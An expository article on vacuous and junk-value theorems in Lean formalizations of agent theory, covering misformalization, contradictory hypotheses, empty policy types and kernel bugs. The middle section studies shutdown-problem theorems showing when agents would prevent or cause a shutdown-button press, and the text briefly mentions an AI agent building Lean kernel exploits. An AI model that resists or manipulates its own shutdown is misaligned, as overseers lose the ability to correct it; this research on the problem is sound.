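# Vacuous and junk-value theorems in Lean formalizations of agent theory

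## What a Lean proof about an agent certifies

Lean is a proof assistant. People write mathematical definitions, statements and proofs in its language, and a computer checks the proofs. It began at Microsoft in the early 2010s as a tool for verifying that software works as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Mathematicians took it up soon after. Most of them build on Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems maintained by Lean's users. A smaller group of researchers uses Lean for theorems about agents, meaning anything that picks actions and does better or worse as a result, such as a learning algorithm, a player in a game, or a decision-maker with a utility function.

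A theorem about agents can pass Lean's check and still provide no information about agents. Some such theorems are vacuous, meaning they are true only because nothing satisfies their hypotheses or because they quantify over an empty collection. For example, "Every even prime above 2 is a perfect square" is true because there are no even primes above 2. Others depend on a junk value, the default result that an operation returns outside its mathematical domain, such as 1/0 = 0 in Lean. In both cases, Lean correctly verifies the theorem as stated.

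### Types, policies and propositions

Every expression in Lean has a type, and `x : T` means that x has type T. The number 3 has type ℕ, the natural numbers, and a function from natural numbers to real numbers has type ℕ → ℝ. Types can also depend on values. *Dependent Type Theory*, a chapter of Lean's official tutorial, gives the example of lists of length n, which have a different type for each n. A function's output type can also depend on its input. If β is a family of types, with one type β a for each a in α, then `(a : α) → β a` is the type of functions that send each a to something in β a.

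That construction suits agents well because what an agent can do depends on the state it is in. Let S be a type of states and, for each state s, let A(s) be the type of actions available there. A policy is a function that chooses an element of A(s) for every s, so its type is `(s : S) → A s`. Suppose there are two states, a door where the agent can open or wait, and a corridor where it can go left, go right or wait. There are 2 × 3 = 6 policies. Let V assign each policy a real number, its value. The model doesn't specify where V comes from, so it could be expected reward, utility, or the average score over many games.

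The model also covers agents with memory, if the elements of S are whole histories, and agents that randomize, if the elements of A(s) are probability distributions over moves.

Lean's *Propositions and Proofs* explains that assertions don't need a separate language from definitions, because one framework can represent both. A proposition P is a type, and a proof of P is an object of that type. A hypothesis therefore works like an argument to a function. A theorem with two hypotheses is a function that takes a proof of each and returns a proof of the conclusion.

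In this notation "every safe policy is optimal" becomes

`∀ p, Safe p → ∀ q, V q ≤ V p`

or, in words: for every policy p, if p is safe, then no policy q has a higher value than p. For most choices of V and Safe this is simply false, so a theorem with this conclusion needs hypotheses that connect safety to value. Here is an invented one with a one-line proof:

```lean
import Mathlib

abbrev Policy (S : Type) (A : S → Type) : Type :=
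  (s : S) → A s

theorem safe_optimal
    (S : Type) (A : S → Type)
    (V : Policy S A → ℝ)
    (Safe : Policy S A → Prop)
    (c : ℝ)
    (h₁ : ∀ p, Safe p → c ≤ V p)
    (h₂ : ∀ p, V p ≤ c) :
    ∀ p, Safe p → ∀ q, V q ≤ V p :=
  fun p hp q => le_trans (h₂ q) (h₁ p hp)
```

The code loads Mathlib and uses "Policy" as an abbreviation for the type of functions that choose an available action in every state. The theorem applies to any type S of states, with a type of actions for each state, any function V that gives every policy a real number, any property Safe of policies, and any real number c. `Prop` is the type of propositions, so `Safe p` is a claim about p that may be true or false. The theorem assumes that every safe policy has value at least c (h₁) and that no policy has value above c (h₂). The colon at the end of the h₂ line marks the end of the assumptions, and the next line is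 the conclusion. Everything after `:=` is proof. For any safe policy p and any policy q, V(q) ≤ c by h₂ and c ≤ V(p) by h₁, so V(q) ≤ V(p) by the Mathlib lemma `le_trans`.

Larger projects usually bundle their assumptions into a structure instead of listing them one by one. A structure is a type whose elements are records with named fields, and some of those fields can be proofs. For example, *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) proves in Lean that two classic learning algorithms, Q-learning and linear temporal-difference learning, converge with probability one. Its structure for a Markov chain (a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one) has three fields: a rule for moving between states, a proof that the rule yields genuine probabilities, and a starting distribution. Bundling assumptions this way is good practice, but a theorem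 beginning "let M be such a chain" then has conditions that are stated in the structure, possibly several files away, and not in the theorem itself.

### What the kernel checks

Hardly anyone writes long proofs in the style of that last line. People use tactics, which are small programs that search for a proof or assemble one, and increasingly they use AI. Either way, the result is an explicit proof object, which Lean passes to the kernel, the small part of Lean that checks whether a proof establishes its formal statement. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as a program with the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the soundness of Lean does not depend on the tactics being correct, because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

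When the kernel accepts `safe_optimal`, a reader can be sure that the conclusion holds for every S, A, V, Safe and c that satisfy h₁ and h₂. The proof has no overlooked cases or unjustified steps. This is a much stronger assurance than a human referee can usually give.

A Lean proof certifies only the formal statement. `Safe` is a variable that ranges over all properties of policies, so the theorem is just as true if `Safe` means "opens the door". In the Lean language reference, the developers distinguish whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and add that Lean can establish only the former. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) call the kernel a "trust boundary" for the same reason in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, an audit of problem sets for automated provers.

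People treated the two questions separately when they checked the best-known recent proof in Lean. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the primes, as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified "both the statement and the proof", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*, from the Slovak news agency TASR, breaks the certificate into four findings: the statement of the hypothesis is right, the library compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. Software could check most of this, but people who know what the Riemann hypothesis is had to judge whether the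 statement was right.

### Misformalization and three other faults

A misformalization is a formal statement whose meaning differs from what its author intended. It is easy to confuse with other problems in Lean, but the remedies for those problems do not fix it.

An author who has no proof yet can write `sorry` in its place, and Lean will process the rest of the file with a warning. The editor puts a blue double check mark beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. The mark can mislead because it also appears when a theorem's own proof is complete but cites an unfinished one. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem relies on, directly or through other theorems, and `sorry` appears there as `sorryAx`.

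The same command also lists any added axioms. Lean's three standard axioms are `propext` (equivalent propositions are equal), `Quot.sound` (related elements are equal in the quotient) and `Classical.choice`, discussed below. Anyone can declare others. In the example above, an author could delete h₁ and instead declare an axiom that safe policies score at least c. The proof would work much as before, but the assumption would appear only in the list of axioms and not in the theorem statement, where a reader would see it. If the new axiom contradicts something Lean can already prove, every statement becomes provable, including that no safe policy is optimal.

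The kernel itself can also have bugs. These are rare, but there were several in 2026. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule on whole numbers. It contained no `sorry`, but it exploited a flaw in how the kernel handled certain nested definitions, so it did not disprove the conjecture. According to the developers' account, quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it three days later to a short proof of False, the proposition that has no proof in a sound system, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of that report. Their release note (Lean, 2026) acknowledges that a malicious program could have used the flaw to get any theorem accepted. Further fixes came in August, and the Lean release notes mention that an OpenAI agent built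 two distinct exploits from one of the reported problems.

The standard defence against kernel bugs is to run several kernels that different people wrote in different programming languages, in the hope that they do not share a bug. For the Riemann hypothesis, the checkers included con-leche and con-ron, which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. This defence works well against kernel bugs, but it cannot detect misformalization because each kernel receives the same statement. If the statement is wrong, they will all correctly accept its proof. `#print axioms` does not detect misformalization either, because a misformalized theorem can have a complete proof from the standard axioms alone.

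### Why agent theory is exposed

Misformalization is a risk in every field, but a greater one in some than in others. The Riemann hypothesis is short to state once the zeta function is defined, and Mathlib has had that definition for years. Many people have proved results about it, so a mistake in the definition would probably have surfaced when someone failed to prove an expected lemma or proved one that should have been false.

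Agent theory has few widely used Lean definitions to draw on. Mathlib supplies probability measures and their general theory, but it defines few of the field's central notions (a policy, an optimal policy, a predictor, a safe agent), and each project tends to write its own. Even in Zhang's careful formalization, the main theorems rest on the project's own definitions of a stochastic vector, a stochastic matrix, irreducibility, aperiodicity and what it means for a sequence to be the output of the learning algorithm. None of these definitions is unusual, but they have had far fewer users than a Mathlib definition, and a definition used for only one theorem gets almost no testing beyond that theorem.

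Zhang also ran into gaps in Mathlib's theorems. The usual proofs of convergence use differential equations, which the library didn't support well enough, so Zhang took another route. Gaps in theorems are less worrying than gaps in definitions, because they create extra work but the author knows about them. A gap in definitions can leave the meaning of the finished theorem uncertain without producing an error message.

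The name of a borrowed definition may not mean what an outsider expects. Zhang's Markov chain structure uses Mathlib's `IsMarkovKernel`, where a "kernel" is a rule that assigns a probability distribution to each state and has nothing to do with Lean's kernel. As Zhang points out, `IsMarkovKernel` guarantees only that the rule yields probability distributions. Someone from reinforcement learning could easily assume from the name that it also guarantees the Markov property, that the future depends on the past only through the present. They could then state a theorem without its most important assumption.

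### Four ways to lose the agent

A definition can be wrong in many ways, four of which are easy to miss in theorems about agents. Each of the four could occur in `safe_optimal` or a similar theorem.

The hypotheses may be unsatisfiable. Suppose the author adds a third hypothesis, that some policy has value above c, perhaps to rule out trivial problems. This contradicts h₂. No agent meets all three conditions, so the theorem applies to no agent, and Lean would also accept a proof of the opposite conclusion from the same hypotheses.

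A type can be empty. If we add a third state to the door and the corridor, and the agent has no actions in it (the end of the game, for example), there are 2 × 3 × 0 = 0 policies. Every claim that begins "for every policy" is then true because there are no policies to check.

A junk value may determine which policy is provably optimal. Suppose V(p) is the total reward of policy p divided by the number of tasks it completes. If p completes no tasks, V(p) is a division by zero, which Lean evaluates to 0. If every policy that completes a task has a negative average reward, a policy that completes none is then optimal under V. Lean's developers reasonably defend the convention as convenient and harmless because ordinary mathematics never divides by zero, but this definition of V does, without any explicit indication. The optimality theorem is not vacuous, since a policy that completes no tasks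 exists and the inequality holds, but it is not a fact about average reward.

The last mechanism is classical choice in a degenerate case. `Classical.choice` produces an object from a proof that one exists, without a method for finding it. A degenerate case is an extreme instance, such as one with a single action, in which a statement loses its content. Suppose a theorem asserts that some predictor always foresees the agent's action. If every state has exactly one action, choice picks an element of A(s) for each s, and the resulting "predictor" is never wrong because no other action is possible. The axiom list does not reveal this problem, because Mathlib uses choice freely and `Classical.choice` normally appears in the list for any theorem about real numbers, whether or not the theorem has content.

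## Hypotheses that no agent can satisfy

A theorem of the form "for every x, if H₁(x), …, Hₙ(x), then C(x)", where x might be an agent, a policy or an environment, is vacuous if no x satisfies all the hypotheses at once. In Lean, that condition is `¬ ∃ x, H₁ x ∧ … ∧ Hₙ x`. It depends on neither C nor the proof, so a theorem can be vacuous even if its proof is long and never uses the contradiction in the hypotheses.

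### From a contradiction to any conclusion

`False` is a proposition with no constructors, which means that nobody can build a proof of it from scratch. The Lean Language Reference's *Truth* pairs it with a function, `False.elim`, that takes a proof of `False` and returns a proof of any proposition at all. Negation uses `False` too: `¬P` abbreviates `P → False`, so a proof of `¬P` is a function that turns a proof of P into a proof of `False`. Two contradictory hypotheses therefore give any conclusion C in one line:

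```lean
theorem anything (P C : Prop) (h : P) (h' : ¬P) : C :=
  False.elim (h' h)
```

Adding the hypothesis that some policy has value above c makes the hypotheses of `safe_optimal` contradictory, so one can also prove the opposite conclusion. The original proof still works because it never uses the added hypothesis. Deleting that hypothesis makes the theorem non-vacuous again.

Listing a theorem's axioms does not reveal an unsatisfiable hypothesis, or any other misformalization. In the forum thread *What lean can't do* (Young, 2022), Yakov Pechersky proved 3 = 4 from the hypothesis 1 = 2, and `#print axioms` reported no axioms. When he replaced the hypothesis with a lemma that 1 = 2, proved by `sorry`, the command reported the `sorry`.

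### An agent that never influences its shutdown button

Here is an invented example. An author wants to prove things about agents under human oversight and writes down two requirements. The agent must not influence its shutdown button. The overseers must be paying attention, so whatever the agent does should change how likely they are to shut it down. Both sound reasonable, and the author bundles them into a structure:

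```lean
import Mathlib

structure OverseenAgent (A : Type) where
  chosen       : A
  welfare      : A → ℝ
  shutdown     : A → ℝ
  baseline     : ℝ
  no_influence : ∀ a, shutdown a = baseline
  oversight    : ∀ a, shutdown a ≠ baseline
```

`A` is the type of available actions, and `chosen` is the one the agent takes. For each action, `welfare` gives the resulting human welfare and `shutdown` gives the probability of shutdown. `baseline` is the probability of shutdown on an ordinary day. The last two fields are the author's requirements. In English, one was about tampering by the agent and the other was about attention from the overseers, but in the code they make opposite claims about the same number.

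```lean
theorem no_such_agent {A : Type} (M : OverseenAgent A) :
    False :=
  M.oversight M.chosen (M.no_influence M.chosen)

theorem maximizes_welfare {A : Type} (M : OverseenAgent A) :
    ∀ a, M.welfare a ≤ M.welfare M.chosen :=
  False.elim (no_such_agent M)

theorem minimizes_welfare {A : Type} (M : OverseenAgent A) :
    ∀ a, M.welfare M.chosen ≤ M.welfare a :=
  False.elim (no_such_agent M)
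```

For the chosen action, `no_influence` proves that the shutdown probability equals the baseline, and `oversight` turns any such proof into a proof of `False`. Both welfare theorems follow from this contradiction. The first is that no action would have been better for people than the one the agent chose, and the second is that none would have been worse. A reader who sees only `maximizes_welfare` will find one harmless-looking hypothesis, that M is an overseen agent.

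The contradiction depends on the field `chosen`. Without it, A could be an empty type, and both requirements would hold because there would be no actions to check. Adding fields, such as a requirement that probabilities lie between 0 and 1, cannot remove the contradiction. Weakening `oversight` from "every action" to "some action" would not remove it either, because `no_influence` rules out even one exception.

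Separating the two ideas helps. Let `press a` be the probability that the overseers press the button after action a, and `works a` the probability that a press succeeds. Then `no_influence` becomes `works a = 1` and `oversight` becomes `press a ≠ baseline`. An agent with two actions satisfies both if the baseline is 0, the overseers press with probability 0.1 after either action, and the button always works. If the first action yields welfare 0 and the second yields 1, an agent that chooses the first is a counterexample to `maximizes_welfare`, and an agent that chooses the second is a counterexample to `minimizes_welfare`. Neither theorem is provable any more, and neither should be, because nothing in the structure connects the agent's choice to welfare.

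Real contradictions are usually harder to see than this one. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a Lean version of formula 7.13.5 in the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, which concerns the zeros of the Fresnel integrals. Its translation back into ordinary language was accepted as faithful. Only a review of the proof showed that two hypotheses, one about the completeness of a list of zeros and one about its order, could not both hold. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a similar conflict in a benchmark problem about periodic words. Checking each hypothesis separately against the source text can miss such conflicts.

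### Theorems whose point is the conflict

`no_such_agent` is the only useful theorem in the file, although it is vacuous by the definition above because it has the same hypothesis as the two welfare theorems. Its conclusion is `False`, so it proves only that its hypotheses conflict. This is equivalent to "there is no overseen agent", which has no hypotheses to satisfy. Impossibility theorems have this form, and it would be a mistake to call them vacuous. But contradictory hypotheses alone do not make a theorem an impossibility result.

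Research on shutdown buttons is a good test. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why this is hard.

The First Theorem concerns a state in which the agent has three options. If it chooses Leave, the button is pressed with probability g. Prevent lowers the probability to f and Cause raises it to h, and the choice affects nothing else about what follows. The agent has preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories (sequences of states and actions). The theorem has six conditions:

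- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other lotteries are available.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts which lottery it would choose or get at the next step, for each action now and each state that might result, and evaluates its actions accordingly.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in which of the three options it took in such states.
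- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability between parts of a lottery that the agent is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
- Better Chances: for any probabilities p > q, the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a chance p of X (otherwise Y) to a chance q of X (otherwise Y).

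The conclusion is that the agent reliably chooses Prevent if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed, and reliably chooses Cause if it has the opposite preference.

The six conditions are consistent, so the theorem is not vacuous. Suppose an agent maximizes the expected number of facts it discovers, and will discover one more fact if it stays on and none if it shuts down. If f, g and h are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the expected number of further facts is 0.9 for Prevent, 0.5 for Leave and 0.1 for Cause. This agent meets all six conditions and chooses Prevent.

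*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates Better Chances with weak preference on both sides, and the theorem doesn't follow from that version. In it, if X is at least as good as Y, a higher chance of X is at least as good as a lower one. An agent that judges every lottery by its worst possible outcome satisfies this condition and the other five. With the probabilities above, all three options could end in shutdown, so this agent is indifferent between them and may well choose Leave. Anyone who formalized the theorem from Thorstad's restatement would be trying to prove something false, though his criticism of the theorem, discussed below, doesn't depend on the slip.

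The Second Theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. Completeness means that for any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. If such an agent has no preference between X and Y, it prefers a third lottery to X exactly when it prefers that lottery to Y, and it prefers X to a third lottery exactly when it prefers Y to that lottery. Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in a short trajectory or in a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer within each length. The agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long trajectory. It prefers one length to the other in at least 30 pairs, so by the First Theorem it will often have a motive to interfere with the button.

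The Third Theorem keeps the three conditions of the Second Theorem and adds patience. It also assumes that a score measures how well the agent does at each step, and that two trajectories with the same scores and the same time of shutdown are equally good to the agent (Pareto Indifference). In the simplest case there are two steps, and ⟨i, j⟩ means scoring i and then j. The agent is patient if, for some e > 0, it prefers ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, j⟩, and ⟨i, j⟩ to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩. Under these conditions, a patient agent either prefers ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to scoring i and shutting down, or prefers scoring i and shutting down to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩. So it will give up e at the first step either to avoid shutdown at the second or to cause it. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent forgoes discovering 50 facts at the first step to stay on and discover 101 at the second.

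All three are conditional theorems, but they become impossibility theorems when a designer adds the behaviour people want as a hypothesis. The six conditions, a preference for the button to stay unpressed, and a choice of Leave cannot all hold. A theorem that derives `False` from these eight requirements is informative. But if someone put them into a structure called `SafeAgent` and proved that every safe agent maximizes welfare, the theorem would be vacuous, because no agent could satisfy the structure.

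### A test for impossibility theorems

One might call an impossibility theorem informative if its conclusion states the conflict openly, as `False` or "no such agent exists", and if every proper subset of its conditions is satisfiable, so that the conflict involves all of them.

The Second Theorem passes. Let X be a short trajectory with 3 facts, X⁺ a short one with 4, and Y a long one with 3. Taking Option Set Independence for granted, five conditions conflict: Transitivity, Completeness, no preference between X and Y, a preference for X⁺ over X, and no preference for X⁺ over Y. Any four of them are compatible, as small examples show:

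| Condition dropped | Preferences that satisfy the other four |
|---|---|
| Transitivity | X⁺ over X, Y over X⁺, indifferent between X and Y |
| Completeness | X⁺ over X, with Y not comparable to either |
| No preference between X and Y | Y over X⁺, X⁺ over X, Y over X |
| Preference for X⁺ over X | Indifferent between all three |
| No preference for X⁺ over Y | X⁺ over X and over Y, indifferent between X and Y |

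The Completeness row describes an agent that ranks short trajectories against each other but does not rank short ones against long ones. The theorem led researchers to such agents. Thornley went on to explore them, and Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues have since trained some in small grid worlds.

As a general criterion, though, the proposal is too weak in some places and too strict in others. `no_such_agent` easily satisfies it if its two requirements count as separate conditions, yet the theorem shows only that its author made a mistake. Thornley's conflicts are interesting because someone might want each condition. For each one, he asks whether a useful agent could be trained to violate it, and whether the violation would help keep the agent shutdownable. On a first look, he finds no condition for which both answers are clearly yes.

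Some informative theorems also fail the subset requirement. If Better Chances were added to the five conditions above, the theorem would fail the test, because the original five still conflict without it. The added condition would be redundant, but the conflict would be just as real.

How one counts the conditions also matters. In Lean, `no_such_agent` has a single hypothesis, M, so the only proper subset of its hypotheses is the empty set, which is trivially satisfiable. Splitting the structure into its fields solves that problem, but some conditions can't be cleanly separated from the others. Option Set Independence, for example, lets Thornley write "the agent prefers X to Y" without naming the other options. Without it, the remaining conditions need rewriting before anyone can ask whether they are compatible.

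It can be hard to tell which condition of an impossibility result a proposed solution gives up. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, for example, Nayebi (2025) sets five criteria for a corrigible agent (one that accepts correction and shutdown). He claims in Proposition 1 that no single reward function can satisfy all five in environments where the agent can switch itself off or rewire its own reward, and where some catastrophes earn positive reward. He then proposes five separate utilities, for deference, access to the off switch, truthfulness, caution and the task itself, and proves that an agent that maximizes their weighted sum in a one-round game meets the four criteria that apply there. He presents the separation of the utilities as the way to avoid the impossibility. But a weighted sum is still a single number, and the one-round game has no rewiring action. A formal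 version would have to establish whether the result depends on separating the utilities or on changing the environment.

### Satisfiable by whom?

The first two rows of the table describe agents that might interest a designer, while the fourth describes an agent that doesn't care about anything. Both kinds of example show that a set of conditions is consistent, but the first kind is much more useful, so it helps to distinguish three levels of severity.

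At worst the conditions are contradictory, as with `OverseenAgent`.

Some sets of conditions are consistent but admit only trivial agents. Suppose an agent satisfies the six conditions of the First Theorem and Completeness, and never reliably chooses Prevent or Cause. By the theorem, it has no preference between the pressed and unpressed outcomes in any state where it could interfere, so by Completeness it is indifferent between them. Suppose also that every pairing of a short trajectory with a long one comes up in some such state. The agent is then indifferent between a short trajectory with 5 facts and a long one with none, and between that long one and a short one with none. By Transitivity, it is indifferent between discovering 5 facts and discovering 0. A completely indifferent agent satisfies all these conditions, so a theorem that assumes them isn't vacuous, but it only covers agents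 that are no use for discovering facts.

In the mildest and most contentious grade, the conditions admit agents with real goals but exclude the agents people are asking about. Thorstad makes roughly this objection to the First Theorem. He extends the setting so that a human can ask the agent to shut down before it acts. He argues that an agent that cares about human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent between obeying and resisting the request, so it is unlikely to satisfy Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. He adds that some agents could satisfy all six conditions and still behave well. If the agent takes the request as evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, it will prefer shutdown, and the theorem then implies that it will choose Cause.

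Thornley considered training agents to be averse to manipulating the button, but doubts that anyone could be confident in the result. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training, or its aversion might fail when the stakes are high enough. Thorstad replies that this worry arises only for agents that are otherwise prepared to ignore urgent requests, and that Thornley hasn't shown future agents will be like that.

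The two agree that the theorem is true but disagree about which agents people will build, which a proof assistant can't settle. The theorem has some value either way, because Thorstad's objection depends on identifying the condition he expects good agents to violate.

### Contradictory axioms

A vacuous theorem does little damage to the rest of a project. To apply `maximizes_welfare` to a particular agent, someone has to supply an element of `OverseenAgent`, and nobody can. An axiom removes that protection:

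```lean
axiom deployed : OverseenAgent Bool

theorem two_eq_three : 2 = 3 :=
  False.elim (no_such_agent deployed)
```

The axiom asserts that an overseen agent with two actions exists. Once it is declared, every proposition has a proof, and the statement of `two_eq_three` has no hypothesis that would make a reader suspicious. The *Axioms* chapter of the Lean reference manual warns that Lean cannot check whether new axioms are consistent.

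The fault reaches every theorem whose proof uses the axiom, directly or through a lemma, even in other files. Many of those theorems may still be true and have other proofs, but the proofs that rely on the axiom are no longer evidence for them. Theorems that don't use it are unaffected, and `#print axioms` lists the axioms each theorem depends on. The command cannot show whether an axiom is harmless or contradictory, so someone still has to examine it. This check matters most in a project meant for others to build on. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), for example, presents its Lean proof of a central theorem about expected utility as a foundation for AI alignment and reward specification.

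An axiom can also be reasonable in another setting but contradictory in Lean. Lean's manual gives an example from programming. In some languages, a function that works on lists of any type can't inspect the elements, so transforming them before or after applying the function gives the same result. This is contradictory as an axiom in Lean, because Lean's classical logic allows a function that returns the empty list if the elements are natural numbers and leaves every other list unchanged.

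Expert readers can miss such conflicts for decades. Kurt Gödel's ontological argument, a formal proof of the existence of God, began to circulate in the early 1970s and attracted much attention. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that nobody noticed the argument's axioms were inconsistent until the automated prover Leo-II found the contradiction in 2013.

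In *Inversion of an axiom is bad*, a forum thread about the proof assistant Rocq, a user who had added an inconsistent axiom asked how to prevent this. A respondent said the only sure methods are to use no axioms or to exhibit a model in which they all hold, and called the second incredibly hard because the model has to cover Rocq's whole logic. Showing that the hypotheses of a single theorem can be satisfied is much easier, since one witness, such as the two-action agent above, is enough.

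That is a good reason to write assumptions as hypotheses. Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues did this when they partly formalized their proof of a conjecture in geometry (*The LeBrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimensions up to 56*, 2026). Their Lean theorem takes up to 17 results from the literature as explicit hypotheses. If they had misstated one, the theorem might be vacuous, but anyone using it would first have to prove the misstated result and would discover the error.

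## Empty policy types and other degenerate cases

A theorem can have consistent hypotheses and still apply to no agents. In the door and corridor example, adding an end state with no actions reduced the number of policies from 6 to 0.

### One dead end removes every policy

A policy must supply an action at every state, so no policy exists if even one state has no actions. By Mathlib's lemma `isEmpty_pi`, the policy type `(s : S) → A s` is empty if and only if `A s` is empty for some `s`. This is true even if the agent can never reach that state, and however many actions it has at other states.

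Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues (2020), in *CertRL*, give an example that shows how much one state can matter. They work in Coq, the former name of the proof assistant Rocq, and describe a turtle on a 5 × 5 grid that can try to move up, down, left or right. With four actions on each of 25 squares, the turtle has 4²⁵ policies, or about 1.1 quadrillion. The game ends when it reaches the green square. Someone who took that literally and gave the turtle no actions on the green square would be left with no policies at all. (CertRL's own definition rules this out.)

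In Lean, with `Policy` as before, a single dead end s₀ gives three results about any property `Safe`:

```lean
theorem dead_end {S : Type} {A : S → Type} (s₀ : S)
    (stuck : A s₀ → False) (Safe : Policy S A → Prop) :
    (∀ p, Safe p) ∧ (∀ p, ¬ Safe p) ∧ ¬ ∃ p, Safe p :=
  ⟨fun p => False.elim (stuck (p s₀)),
   fun p _ => stuck (p s₀),
   fun ⟨p, _⟩ => stuck (p s₀)⟩
```

The hypothesis `stuck` states that there are no actions at s₀, by turning any such action into a proof of `False`. Each part of the proof assumes a policy p and applies `stuck` to p's action at s₀. So every policy is safe, every policy is unsafe, and no safe policy exists.

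An author who tries to prove that some policy is safe will therefore get stuck and probably find the dead end, but one who only proves things about every policy won't get stuck in this way.

Checking that the hypotheses are consistent doesn't help either. Both hypotheses of `safe_optimal` are true in the environment with the end state, because both are claims about every policy and the policy type is empty. The value function V is then the only function from that type to its codomain, and the bound c can take any value. A useful witness for this theorem has to include a safe policy as well as an environment.

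Giving the agent memory makes dead ends easier to create. In *J-P* (2024), a paper on decision processes and probabilistic programs, an agent's strategy is a function of the whole history of states. If even one history could end in a state without actions, no strategy would exist. Randomized strategies wouldn't exist either, because the probabilities in a distribution must add up to 1, and with no actions they add up to 0.

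### Outcomes, safe policies, programs and players

The same sum rules out lotteries when the set of outcomes is empty. Any preference relation over lotteries is then complete and transitive, since there are no lotteries to compare. But there still exists a utility function u on outcomes that represents the agent's preferences, meaning that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected value of u. There is exactly one function out of an empty set, and it meets this condition because there are no lotteries. So proving that something exists is a good test only if that thing can't exist in the degenerate case.

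A type of safe policies can be empty even when the agent has plenty of policies. In Lean, `{p : Policy S A // Safe p}` is the subtype of policies that satisfy `Safe`, and it is empty exactly when no policy does. Suppose an author wants a safe policy to be less risky than every alternative, and writes

`∀ q, risk p < risk q`

as the definition of `Safe p`. The variable q ranges over all policies, including p, and no policy is less risky than itself. Every theorem about the subtype is then vacuous, although `Policy S A` may have a quadrillion elements. This is really an unsatisfiable hypothesis, but it is harder to see once it is part of a type. Adding `q ≠ p →` after the quantifier fixes the contradiction. Even then, two policies that tie for the lowest risk leave the subtype empty, so the author may want `≤` instead.

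Theorems about programs that play games against each other can be vacuous in a similar way. For example, a library might contain only two programs, each of which simulates its opponent and then copies its move. Neither program halts, whether it faces the other or a copy of itself. If an author admits only programs that halt against everything in the library, none remain. If the author keeps both, the theorem "whenever a program moves, it cooperates" is true of both, but so is "whenever a program moves, it defects", because neither program ever moves.

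A game with no players has exactly one strategy profile, because a profile is a function that assigns a strategy to each player. This profile is a Nash equilibrium, because there is no player who could gain by changing strategy. If a game has a player with no strategies, it has no profiles and therefore no equilibria. Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed (randomized) strategies is therefore true for games without players but false when some player has no strategies.

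Lyu and Li (2026), in *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean*, exclude both cases. Their basic structure for a game requires at least one player and at least one strategy for each player. The theorem holds without the requirement on players, but their proof relies on it. The proof embeds the space of mixed profiles in a larger simplex, with one coordinate for every strategy of every player. A simplex is a set of lists of nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. With no players, the larger simplex has no coordinates and therefore no points, so the single empty profile can't be mapped into it.

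Excluding the zero-player game loses nothing here and is essential for some theorems. Suppose someone claims to prove that there is a game in which every equilibrium gives every player their best possible payoff. The game with no players is a correct but uninteresting witness. Allowing it only adds a trivial case to a theorem about every game, but it may be the only case that an existence theorem establishes.

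### One action everywhere

The opposite extreme is an agent with exactly one action in every state. It has 1 × 1 × … × 1 = 1 policy, and that policy is optimal however one measures value. Every predictor of the agent is also perfect, provided it guesses only actions that are available:

```lean
theorem one_action {S : Type} {A : S → Type}
    (one : ∀ s, ∀ a b : A s, a = b)
    (V : Policy S A → ℝ) (p q : Policy S A) :
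    V q ≤ V p ∧ ∀ s, q s = p s :=
  ⟨le_of_eq (congrArg V (funext fun s => one s (q s) (p s))),
   fun s => one s (q s) (p s)⟩
```

Here p is the agent's policy. In the first half of the conclusion, q is a rival policy, and in the second, it is a predictor that guesses an action for each state. The hypothesis `one` makes any two actions in the same state equal, so p and q agree everywhere and have the same value. The proof uses no information about V, how the predictor works, or what the agent wants.

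Unlike the theorems about empty types, this one isn't vacuous, because the agent exists. Banning the case wouldn't make sense, because a general theorem about decision processes should cover Markov chains. *Permissive Supervisor Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes through Learning* (2017) points out that a Markov chain is a decision process with one action in every state. It is better to add a hypothesis only to the theorems that depend on the agent having a choice.

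Assuming that some state has two different actions makes it possible for a predictor to be wrong, but this is often too weak for a claim about optimality. If the agent never reaches that state, it has two policies with the same value, and both are still optimal. A claim about optimality would need the stronger hypothesis that two policies differ in value.

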